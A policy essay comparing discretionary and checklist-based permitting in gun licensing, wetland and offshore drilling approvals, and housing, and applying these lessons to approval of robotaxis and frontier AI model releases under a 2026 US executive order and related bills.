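We can see what judgement adds to a checklist by looking at people whom an official refused even though they met every fixed requirement. Massachusetts is the best place to look. Its local police chiefs can refuse a licence to someone they consider unsuitable, even if no automatic bar, such as a felony conviction, applies. *Bruen* ended the state's separate requirement to show a good reason to carry a gun, but left this power in place.

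In December 2013, Hemenway and Hicks surveyed the police chiefs of the state's 351 cities and towns, and 121 replied. Half of those who replied made about two or fewer discretionary refusals a year. The common reasons were false information on the form, a history of assault (often domestic), alcohol or drug abuse, and mental health problems. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, many refusals involved repeated emergency calls to a home over drinking and domestic violence. Officers had been to these applicants' homes, but the applicants had no felony convictions for a records search to find.

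This is an example of discretionary review working well. The chief has relevant information that isn't on the list and rarely uses it. Still, two-thirds of the chiefs didn't reply to the survey. Those who did were describing their own decisions, and a large majority wanted to keep the power, as one might expect. The survey also didn't follow the people who were turned down, so we don't know how many would have hurt anyone.

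State records also suggest that refusals were rare. Chiefs rejected 1.8% of applications for carry licences and firearms identification cards between 2010 and 2015, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Mass chiefs approve most gun permits*. The refusal rate rose from 2% to 4% after Massachusetts tightened its gun laws in 2014 and gave chiefs more discretion, according to Nicodemo's *Report finds stricter gun laws don't prevent law-abiding citizens from getting guns* (2017). Jack McDevitt, who led the research, found no evidence that chiefs were abusing their power, but he was not quite neutral because he had also led the commission that recommended giving them that power.

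Officials can deter applicants or restrict the licences they grant without raising the refusal rate. Jim Wallace of the Gun Owners Action League told CommonWealth Beacon that some chiefs made applicants write an essay on gun law, and that others told people informally not to bother applying, which left no refusal to count. Officials replied that this was too rare to affect the figures. Commenters on the article also complained that some cities approved licences but restricted them to hunting or target practice.

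The rate also varied widely from town to town. Monson refused about 7.5% of applicants and Duxbury refused two people out of nearly 1,100, a fortyfold difference. Some of this may reflect who applied, and the figures include automatic refusals, but the residents of Monson are unlikely to have been forty times as dangerous. The chief in Westfield, John Camerota, turned down only about one applicant in 200 because he preferred not to go beyond the automatic bars. He said that a refusal was sometimes based on "a gut feeling" and that he would like the state to take over the job.

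Supporters of discretion point to cases like that of Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. The FBI had interviewed him, but Florida's fixed criteria did not let the licensing authorities act on that. John Rosenthal, the founder of Stop Handgun Violence, told CommonWealth Beacon that he had no doubt Massachusetts would have refused Mateen. Rosenthal had the benefit of hindsight. A police chief would have had to know about the interview and distinguish Mateen from the many people the FBI interviews who never hurt anyone.

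Many of the chiefs' reasons could be written as fixed criteria. A state could refuse a permit to anyone whose home had three emergency calls about domestic violence in two years, and it would then treat applicants in Monson and Duxbury alike. The violent-misdemeanour bar works this way. The rule would be cruder than a good chief's judgement, since it would also refuse permits to victims who had phoned for help, but the drafters could write exceptions. An AI regulator with discretion could publish its reason for each refusal and turn the reasons that recur into fixed criteria, though this would work only for hazards that come up more than once.

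### Bribes, favours and applications that nobody decides

When officials have discretion over approvals, some applicants will try to buy a favourable decision. In 2016, federal prosecutors charged Alex Lichtenstein, who sold help with gun licence applications in Brooklyn, with bribing officers in the New York City police department's License Division. Prosecutors said officers approved his clients quickly and with little scrutiny. Lichtenstein pleaded guilty and received a 32-month sentence. Several former officers also pleaded guilty.

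In Santa Clara County, California, the sheriff could decide who had "good cause" to carry a gun, and few ordinary residents got a permit. A civil jury found the sheriff, Laurie Smith, guilty of corruption and misconduct in November 2022, a few days after she resigned. The allegations included favouring campaign donors and other well-connected people for permits. Her office had also left ordinary people's applications undecided. This may be worse than a refusal, because the applicant has no decision to appeal and no stated reason to dispute.

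Fixed criteria would have removed much of the opportunity for bribery in both places, because a qualified applicant who can compel approval has no reason to pay for it. But clerks can still corrupt a shall-issue system by taking money to overlook an unqualified applicant's conviction or to move an application to the top of the pile.

Fixed criteria do not prevent delay either. In 2025, the US Justice Department sued the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department over carry permits, which were shall-issue by then. According to the complaint, the sheriff's department received nearly 4,000 new applications over 15 months and approved two. The department blamed a staff shortage. Whatever the cause, an applicant who has waited a year still has no permit, which is presumably why *Bruen* left room for challenges over long waits.

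An AI company has far more at stake than someone who wants to carry a pistol, because a few months' head start on a rival could be worth billions of dollars. The company can also offer jobs, donations and political support without paying a bribe. But a regulator with six applicants wouldn't have a backlog of thousands in which to lose an application, and each applicant could afford lawyers. Small developers would be the most exposed to a slow or biased AI regulator, since their position is closer to that of the ordinary residents of Santa Clara County.

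### The check that Florida didn't finish

Florida has been a shall-issue state since 1987, and its Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services issues the permits. In June 2018, the *Tampa Bay Times* reported that the department had issued permits from early 2016 to early 2017 without completing one of the required background checks. The check used a federal database that includes people the law bars from having guns for reasons other than a conviction, such as some mental health histories. The employee responsible couldn't log in to the system and didn't get the problem fixed.

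Once the department found out, it completed the checks on 365 applications that needed further review and revoked 291 of the permits, about four out of five. It said it had run its other criminal background checks throughout.

The list covered the hazard, the evidence existed, and the law required officials to refuse these applicants. The loss came at the second step in the earlier table, because nobody looked at the evidence, so a more detailed checklist would have made no difference.

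The mistake was also hard to notice from outside. The state handled more than 200,000 applications during the period, so 291 wrong approvals changed the overall approval rate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Wrongly refused applicants would soon have complained, but the people the department wrongly approved had no reason to.

The simplest protection is to block the permit until the result of every check is in the file. If a login then breaks, applications pile up and applicants' complaints expose the fault. Florida's process let permits be issued without a result, much as federal law lets a gun sale go ahead when a background check is late. Occasionally submitting a test application that ought to fail would also have exposed the problem.

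A similar lapse could happen with AI. Suppose a checklist requires a report from an independent laboratory, and a busy official ticks the box because the report has arrived. The official would then issue the permit even if the report's last page records that the system failed. Texas avoids this problem for most of its checklist for driverless vehicles, but only because it asks for signatures and so gives officials little evidence to overlook.

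### A person has a record

Gun permits work as well as they do largely because applicants have lived for at least 18 years, and courts, hospitals and emergency dispatchers have recorded some of what they did. A background check searches these records, which applicants didn't write and can't edit.

The fixed criteria that do best in the gun research, like the bar on people with violent misdemeanours, rely on an applicant's past conduct. They have no direct equivalent for a new AI system, which has no such history. Nearly everything an official can learn about the system comes from tests that the developer designed or paid for, when the developer most wanted a good result. Criteria based on past conduct could work better for a later decision, such as whether a robotaxi company may enter a second city, because by then there are crash reports and complaints from the first.

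The FDA's experience with radiology software suggests caution in relying on a developer's record when the system itself has none. Companies whose earlier products had been cleared still submitted applications with faulty tests. A bad record may be more informative than a good one, because a company that has hidden crashes is a worse risk with any software.

It is also harder to know what to put on the list for AI than for guns. Researchers can follow thousands of gun buyers with a particular conviction and count how many commit another crime. A regulator of frontier models has only a few dozen systems to learn from, and each generation differs from the last in ways that may matter. The regulator can require a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, because the danger is obvious, but it has very little data on what score predicts harm.

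This weakens the case for both a fixed checklist and discretion. The Massachusetts police chiefs added information because their officers had been to applicants' homes. An official who has only the developer's file can refuse to approve an AI system but has no independent grounds for doing so. To be in the chiefs' position, the official would need staff who can test the system, or access to the results of other people's tests.

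## Standard permits against individual review: the evidence from environmental and building permits

In the United States, a builder who wants to fill part of a wetland usually needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. Since the 1970s, the Corps has written general permits in advance for classes of work, such as boat ramps or small housing developments, and reviewed all other projects one at a time.

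### Two ways to get permission to fill a wetland

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) put 57 nationwide general permits into force on 15 March 2026, for five years. The Clean Water Act allows a general permit only for similar activities that do minimal harm, separately and together. Many of the permits cover projects that damage half an acre or less, according to a letter to the Corps from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents the interests of small businesses within the federal government. The permit for commercial buildings now lists AI data centres as an example of the projects it covers.

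In more than half of cases, the builder reads the terms, decides that the work meets them, and starts without notifying the Corps. Other general permits require a notice, which takes about 11 hours to prepare, and an engineer in one of the Corps's 39 district offices then checks whether the harm would be minimal. The engineer can add conditions or insist on an individual permit, so this is not strictly ministerial approval. But the builder may usually start if the office hasn't answered within 45 days of receiving a complete notice.

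| | General permit, no notice | General permit, with notice | Individual permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone whose work meets the written terms | The same, if the engineer agrees that the harm is minimal | Anyone whose work fits no general permit |
| What the Corps checks first | Nothing about the project | The project's harm, alone and combined with others | Environmental effects and the wider public interest |
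| Uses a year | About 31,700 | About 21,700 | Probably the low thousands |
| Average processing time, 2024 | None | 55 days | 253 days |

(The number of individual permits is a rough figure based on earlier years.)

The number of projects that need any permit may change soon. In September 2026, EPA and the Army asked for more comments on which waters the Act should cover (EPA 2026).

### What individual review costs the applicant

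The most quoted figures on wetland permits come from Sunding and Zilberman (2002), in *The economics of environmental regulation by licensing*. They found that the average individual permit took 788 days and cost the applicant $271,596, compared with 313 days and $28,915 for a nationwide permit. These figures exclude the cost of changing the project or making up for lost wetland. They are at least 25 years old, but people still cite them as if they were current.

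Applicants spent 383 of the 788 days preparing the application, which leaves 405. The Corps's figure of 253 days is counted from when the application is complete, so the wait seems to have fallen by more than a third, if the samples are comparable.

The Corps estimates that a nationwide permit costs $5,289 to $17,631 and that an individual permit affecting up to three acres costs $21,157 to $42,314. It took these figures from a 2001 study and adjusted them for inflation to 2024 dollars. When a commenter asked for new research, the Corps answered that it uses reliable data.

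None of these comparisons shows how much time individual review would add to the *same* project, because the projects that need individual permits are bigger and more complicated and would probably take longer under any system. The difference in delay can also reduce damage, since a builder who can save six months by damaging 0.5 acres instead of 0.7 has a good reason to redraw the plans. The Corps counts this as one of the main ways its general permits protect wetlands. A fixed threshold can therefore do some good even when no official reviews the project.

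The SBA Office of Advocacy wants the Corps to reconsider the half-acre limits and to try a nationwide permit first for every project. Home builders told the office that the limits exclude projects with minimal effects. They may well be right about their own projects, but the limits also restrain the combined effects of all projects.

### When small harms add up

Suppose that a river basin has 1,000 acres of wetland, which soak up water in a storm. Filling half an acre removes 0.05% of it, and no engineer could measure the effect on flooding. After 400 such projects, a fifth of the wetland has gone, and the town downstream floods. Every individual finding of minimal harm was correct. (In the Stanislaus well case, too, each new well could meet every standard in the ordinance while the aquifer fell.)

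This is a particular problem for ministerial approval because, unless the checklist accounts for the total, the 400th applicant has the same right to a permit as the first.

The Clean Water Act requires the combined harm to wetlands from permitted projects to be minimal. The Army Corps of Engineers measures this as the total harm from all uses of one nationwide permit in a region while that permit is in force. But houses, shops and roads in the same valley can fall under different nationwide permits, so their harm is counted in separate totals. The Corps's district engineer also chooses the region, which can be a lake, a watershed, a county, a state or a whole Corps district. This choice affects whether a loss looks minimal, since 50 acres is half the wetland in a watershed with 100 acres but only 0.5% in a county with 10,000. About 59% of uses involve no notice, so nobody has a complete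 list of uses to add up.

The Gulf Coast Pipeline shows that a standard permit can cover even a very large project. It carries oil 485 miles from Oklahoma to the Texas coast and crosses federal waters roughly 2,000 times. The Army Corps of Engineers treated each crossing as a separate project, so the pipeline could use a nationwide permit. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2015.

There is good evidence that losing wetlands makes flooding worse. Taylor and Druckenmiller (2022), in *Wetlands, Flooding, and the Clean Water Act*, compared changes in land cover with flood insurance claims across the United States. They estimated that each hectare of wetland lost between 2001 and 2016 added an average of $1,840 a year to claims, and more than $8,000 in developed areas. Brody and colleagues (2007) mapped section 404 permits in coastal Texas and Florida over 12 years and found that some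 types were associated with more flooding, after allowing for other differences between watersheds. This is a correlation, and places with many permits also have many new roads and roofs, which themselves make flooding worse.

Aronoff and Rafey (2023) studied a rule meant to keep wetland losses from accumulating. Developers in Florida can fill a wetland if they pay someone to restore wetland elsewhere. From 1995 to 2020, this trade created $2.4 billion of net benefit compared with leaving the wetlands alone, but it also moved wetlands away from places where they had prevented floods. A tax set according to local flood risk would have prevented $1.6 billion of new flood damage and kept more than two-thirds of the gains. The study is about offsets and doesn't compare general with individual permits, but it does show that a rule can keep a total steady without preventing harm if the total measures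 the wrong thing.

A general permit could limit cumulative effects without case-by-case judgement. For example, it could close automatically in any watershed where builders had filled 50 acres. The Corps's regional engineers can already suspend a nationwide permit in part of the country. But a cap works only if every user reports, which would rule out the least burdensome kind of general permit, the kind that requires no notice.

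### How the Deepwater Horizon well was approved

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out under almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency in charge, had approved the well without a detailed environmental review of it.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency writes a full impact statement for an action that may do significant harm, and a shorter assessment if it isn't sure. It can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already decided are normally harmless. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) traced what happened with Macondo:

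1. In April 2007, the Service finished full impact statements for its five-year national leasing programme and for a series of lease sales in the Gulf.
2. In October 2007, it wrote a shorter assessment of the sale that included BP's site, and found no new significant impact.
3. By April 2009, it had approved BP's exploration plan and a revised version, both under a categorical exclusion.
4. From May 2009, it approved four applications to drill under another exclusion. It approved two of them on the day BP submitted them, the second just five days before the blowout.

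The Service had created these exclusions in 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was common. The exclusion for exploration plans covered the central and western Gulf, with exceptions that included "relatively untested deepwater" and "new or unusual technology". By 2010, companies had drilled more than 3,700 deepwater wells in the Gulf, compared with about 330 by 1986, so an official could reasonably say that deep water was no longer untested. But the technology had also changed greatly in the 1990s, and nobody had reviewed whether the exclusion still made sense.

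The reviewers relied on the earlier statements for the effects of an oil spill. One of those statements estimated a 69–86% chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more over 40 years, but it discussed large spills only in broad classes, the highest being anything over 10,000 barrels. Its probability analysis left out the 1979 blowout of Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months, because it happened outside US waters.

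BP's own plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Another office in the Service compared this number with BP's response plan, in which the company claimed to be ready for 300,000, but the worst-case figure never entered the environmental review. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) criticized the agency because one part of it didn't know what another was doing. Macondo leaked about 62,000 barrels a day at its peak, less than half the worst case already in the agency's files.

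### The category and the deadline

Congress had given the Service at most 30 days to approve or reject an exploration plan. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar told a senator that the exclusion "in part relates to" this limit, according to a transcript in emptywheel's *Sheldon Whitehouse Lists the NEPA Exclusions* (2010). The excuse is plausible, because staff with 30 days for each plan have a strong incentive to use a category that lets them skip the assessment.

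The exclusion seems to have been a more important failure than the 30-day limit, though. If Congress had allowed 90 days but kept the exclusion, reviewers still would not have been required to study a spill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*, the same project would probably have had closer environmental scrutiny in the eastern Gulf, where the 30-day limit applied but the exclusion did not. The limit also applied only to exploration plans, so it can't explain why the Service approved drilling applications within a day.

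Removing the exclusion but keeping the deadline would have been an improvement, though the deadline would still have been tight. The Council on Environmental Quality thought that rigorous analysis was possible even within 30 days, partly because the agency may have had some freedom to decide when an application was complete and the 30 days began. It recommended reviewing the exclusions and, separately, continuing to ask Congress to remove the limit. After the spill, the agency stopped using the exclusion in the Gulf while it carried out the review.

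A proper assessment in 2009 probably would not have prevented the blowout. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the disaster was preventable, but it traced the immediate causes to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean (quoted in Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*). On the day of the explosion, for example, the crew misread a crucial pressure test, which no environmental assessment a year earlier could have caught. But an assessment might have examined how BP would stop a leak a mile underwater. The Service had warned in its own study of deepwater drilling in 2000 that this could take up to 120 days.

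The commission also found that neither the industry nor the government was adequately prepared for the risks of deepwater drilling. Its report contains some evidence that discretion alone would not have helped. Four days before the blowout, BP asked to place a cement plug unusually deep in the well, which required an exception to the rules. An official with full power to refuse approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

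### When Californian cities could no longer refuse

The best evidence for ministerial approval comes from housing, where false refusals are the bigger worry. An accessory dwelling is a small second home on the plot of an existing house, such as a converted garage or a garden cottage. Many Californian cities used to judge each one at a public hearing, where neighbours could object.

A state law ended those hearings in 2003 and made approval ministerial, but few people built accessory dwellings because cities still set the conditions for approval. A city could require a very large plot or extra parking spaces, knowing that hardly any applications would meet these conditions, and still approve every one that did. New state laws began limiting the conditions cities could set in 2017 and tightened those limits in 2020.

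Applications then rose fast. Los Angeles received 90 in 2015, 80 in 2016 and 1,980 in 2017, according to *ADU Update* (Garcia 2017), a report for the Terner Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Across the state, cities issued fewer than 10,000 permits in 2018 and well over 20,000 in 2022.

Ministerial approval doesn't explain the whole increase. The same laws made the homes cheaper to build by cutting fees and parking requirements. Rents and house prices were rising, and loans were cheap for part of the period. Some owners were legalizing homes that already existed. In Los Angeles, a lawsuit had held up permits in 2016, although the 2015 count was hardly higher. Oakland and San Francisco had loosened their own rules, and their applications grew sharply in 2016, before the state law took effect. Still, rents and interest rates can't easily explain a 25-fold rise in one year in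 Los Angeles. The weak results after 2003 suggest that what was on the list mattered at least as much as removing the power to refuse.

Manville and colleagues (2023), in *Does Discretion Delay Development?*, found that apartment buildings in Los Angeles that qualified for ministerial approval got their permits 28% faster than those that needed discretionary review, after allowing for differences between the projects and their neighbourhoods. Developers partly choose which route to take, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the developers who chose each route.

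Neither set of figures measures harm. Issuing more permits is a success only if the homes are acceptable. That is a fairly safe assumption for a garden cottage, since the building code still applies and the worst likely result is an annoyed neighbour. California also dealt sensibly with cumulative effects. A city can decide in advance which areas allow accessory dwellings, based on water, sewers, traffic and public safety, but it can't refuse the 500th one because the sewers are full.

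### Do officials know where to look?

Discretion is valuable only if officials can tell which cases deserve attention. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, which reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment covered inspections of working factories, not permits.

For two years, the regulator inspected a randomly chosen half of the 960 industrial plants in the sample about twice as often as the rest. It could normally decide which plants to visit, but it had to assign the extra inspections at random. The extra visits produced more citations, but compliance improved only slightly.

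The researchers thought the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants, not that inspections were useless, because inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on those visits than on the ones the regulator chose. When it chose for itself, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones it suspected most ten times. The researchers fitted a model of these choices to the experiment and estimated that the regulator's own inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

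So officials had useful knowledge that would have gone unused under a fixed rule of equal visits. But the study also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The threefold figure depends on the model being right, whereas the small effect of the extra inspections comes directly from the experiment.

Permit officials probably have a weaker basis for their hunches than inspectors do. An inspector in Gujarat could remember last year's visit or see black smoke over the wall, while an official with a new application has only the plans. So the result supports discretion most strongly where officials choose which existing permit holders to check. A regulator could copy part of the experiment by choosing a small share of its checks at random. If these turned up as many serious problems as the checks officials chose, the officials'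 judgement wouldn't be adding much.

### Many copies, approved separately

Small risks could also accumulate with AI. Suppose that 300 hospitals each ask permission to use the same AI agent to order medicines. Each application shows a small risk to one hospital's patients, and each reviewer reasonably approves it. Then a shortage begins, every copy orders extra stock on the same morning, and the country runs out. No reviewer was responsible for assessing what 300 copies would do together. A milder but real example is the robotaxis that stopped across San Francisco during the 2025 power cut, all of which belonged to one company with one permit.

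The parallel with wetlands is weak for many AI harms, because the total is the number of copies times the harm from each. If a robotaxi fleet doubles and so do its crashes, a reviewer who knew the crash rate per mile already had the necessary information. Wetland loss is different because each additional acre lost does more damage as less wetland remains. Separate review will miss this kind of harm from AI only where the copies interact or draw on something limited, such as a stock of medicine, a road or a team of remote operators.

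Copies of an AI agent are also easier to count than wetland fills. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers knows how many customers use it, but the developer of a model that anyone can download does not. Faults are easier to correct too, because one update can fix every copy, while a filled wetland is very hard to restore. But a single bug could make 300 identical agents fail in the same minute, a risk that 400 separate builders don't pose.

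The right unit for adding up harm is also less obvious for the hospital agents than for water. Harm to water can be added up by watershed, although the Corps doesn't always do this. For the agents, the unit might be a country, a supply chain or everyone who buys a particular drug, and a permit law would have to choose one before anybody could set a cap.

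## Approval of frontier AI model releases in the United States

No US law requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier model. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline, and OpenAI held back its newest model at the government's request. The federal government has a written framework for frontier models, but officials have shown it only to companies they invited, whereas Texas and California published their requirements for robotaxi companies before enforcing them.

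### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model called Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Some officials publicly likened the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, and a draft order from May would have given the government up to 90 days with each new model. President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

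1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might be companies that run power grids or hospitals, which could use the model to find their own weaknesses before criminals do.

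The order sets no interval between the partners' access and public release. It also has no rule for reviews that are unfinished after 30 days. Some proposals would let the developer release the model at that point.

Section 3(c) of the order states that none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Read literally, this statement limits only that section, so an agency could still use a power it already had under another law.

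The Commerce Department did so ten days later. It can require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology, and giving that technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. On 12 June, it barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version open to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

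The government was worried about vulnerabilities that could let people misuse the models, according to DW. Researchers at Amazon had found the problem, and Anthropic added new safeguards. In late June, officials let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The letter that ended the ban, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wrote, in vague terms, that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

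OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites both Altman's statement and the Axios report.

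### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the details of the voluntary process. On 4 August, they went through the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and made clear that they would not publish them.

Most of what the public knows comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials share the review, so no single office is responsible for it. During the 30 days, government employees' access is limited, and detailed logs record who uses the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which is sensible because a test of an early version might miss abilities that the model gains later in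 training.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. These releases are the hardest to undo because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch Fable off within hours.

Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the framework's text, list of trusted partners and legal basis. The administration reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's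 *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

The government cited exemptions for classified information, for information that another law protects, and for internal deliberations and other privileged material. The last exemption may be the weakest basis for withholding the framework itself, since officials discussed the framework with outside companies four days after the date on the document.

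### Discretion without published criteria

Approval of a frontier model release is clearly discretionary under the functional test from the Westwood case, because a developer can't compel approval without knowing what it must prove. California's standard for driverless cars is also vague, but a robotaxi company at least knows which topics its safety case must cover and can request a hearing if the state refuses.

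In June, outside researchers found a weakness in a model that was already on sale, and officials had the discretion to act without first finding that weakness on a list. Texas officials don't have this freedom when they approve driverless cars, because they must follow a checklist. Discretion also let federal officials restore access to Mythos 5 in stages, starting with a few American organizations.

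Without a full public explanation, however, other developers couldn't learn much from the case, and outsiders couldn't judge whether the weakness was serious or whether rival models shared it. If the department had described the weakness in general terms and said how much improvement it wanted, OpenAI could have tested GPT-5.6 for the same problem before its own launch.

That secrecy adds to the suspicion of favouritism. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the ban might be another attempt to hurt the company. The government also held back OpenAI's model, which counts somewhat against this. But OpenAI had a launch limited for 12 days, while Anthropic lost products that customers were already using. There may have been a good technical reason for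 the difference, but nobody can check.

According to Fortune (2026), smaller developers complain that they don't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Unlike the companies at the White House meeting, a start-up planning next year's model can't tell whether it will face a review, so it can't set aside time for one or prepare the evidence.

Court review is also missing. Section 5(c) of the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government, and a company that limits a release "voluntarily" has no decision to appeal. The export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court, though a company can still argue that a control is unconstitutional. Anthropic's most practical option was to negotiate with the department that had imposed the ban. Epstein's complaint about the bargaining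 power of permit agencies applies especially strongly here. DW reported that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

The secrecy also makes the system very hard to evaluate. Outsiders can't tell how many models officials have reviewed, how many changed as a result, or how many harmless ones were delayed.

### The administration, its critics and the companies

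The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the United States ahead in AI. The order itself rejects "overly burdensome regulation". On this view, a voluntary arrangement lets the government see dangerous models early without making every developer deal with a permanent agency.

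The administration can also point out that its interventions were brief. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, and OpenAI had to wait 12 days to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. Tesla waited much longer for its robotaxi permit in Nevada.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping the questions in the government's hacking test secret, but not the standard for passing it. If the questions were published, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which techniques officials worry about most. Driving examiners similarly publish which mistakes fail a learner without revealing the test route in advance.

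The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It objects to the lack of disclosure and court review. It gives the hypothetical example of the Republican National Committee getting early access to a powerful model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. No published rule would prevent this, though there is no evidence that anything like it has happened.

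Adam Conner, who wrote that article, makes a similar case in the legal publication Lawfare, where his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also criticizes the order, calling it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* places the order in a wider pattern of broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

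The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The framework may be too weak to stop a company that refuses to cooperate and still give officials too much power over companies that do.

Companies have mostly complied in public. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry wanted to return to the previous administration's style of regulation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases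 and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

### Why a fixed list is hard to write

A checklist is much harder to write for a frontier model than for a robotaxi, because everyone agrees what a robotaxi is for. A frontier model can write software, explain a blood test and negotiate with a supplier, and an agent built on it may be able to log in to a company's servers. The drafters would have to list the model's dangerous uses before all of its uses are known.

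Even a known danger is hard to test for. Suppose that a model can break into a certain kind of network in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of never succeeding, while a criminal who tries a thousand times will almost certainly get in. A fixed test therefore has to specify the tester's number of attempts, tools and level of skill, and those specifications can go out of date as quickly as the models do.

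Lawmakers often decide which models to regulate by the computing power used in training, because it is easy to check. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But training methods keep getting more efficient, so a model below the threshold next year may be more capable than one above it today. The bill lets officials raise the threshold by regulation, which would exempt more models, but not lower it.

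The reply is that a regulator can test for a few specific dangers without a complete list. Just Security published an argument that the order's hacking benchmark is a sound basis for a mandatory regime because it can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. For example, an examiner could build a simulated hospital network with 50 known weaknesses and count how many the model exploits in a day without help. Only a handful of developers would ever take such a test, but catching one dangerous model could justify a large expense.

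Under the order, a high score only makes a model "covered"; it doesn't determine whether the developer may release it. A permit law would need a second threshold for that, and probably a different kind of test, because a dangerous ability matters less if the public can't use it. Fable was the public version of Mythos, and in June the government was concerned about possible misuse. A test of raw ability would show little about how easily a user could bypass the safeguards, so the regulator might give a skilled team a week to try.

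Narrow tests could then set a minimum standard that every developer knows in advance, leaving officials discretion over dangers that nobody has tested for. An official who used that discretion would have to explain what the tests had missed, which would make the decision much easier to review than one based on an unpublished framework.

### Who would have to prove what

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system. But the bill sets no score that a system has to reach, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with alarming test results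 unless Congress or another agency intervened.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 22 July 2026. The bill relies mainly on outside verifiers. A developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when deploying it, but wouldn't need approval. Large developers would also have to file a yearly statement of their ownership and contact details, and pay a fee, before they could develop or deploy a frontier model. This requirement is close to a ministerial permit, though it doesn't depend on any test of the model.

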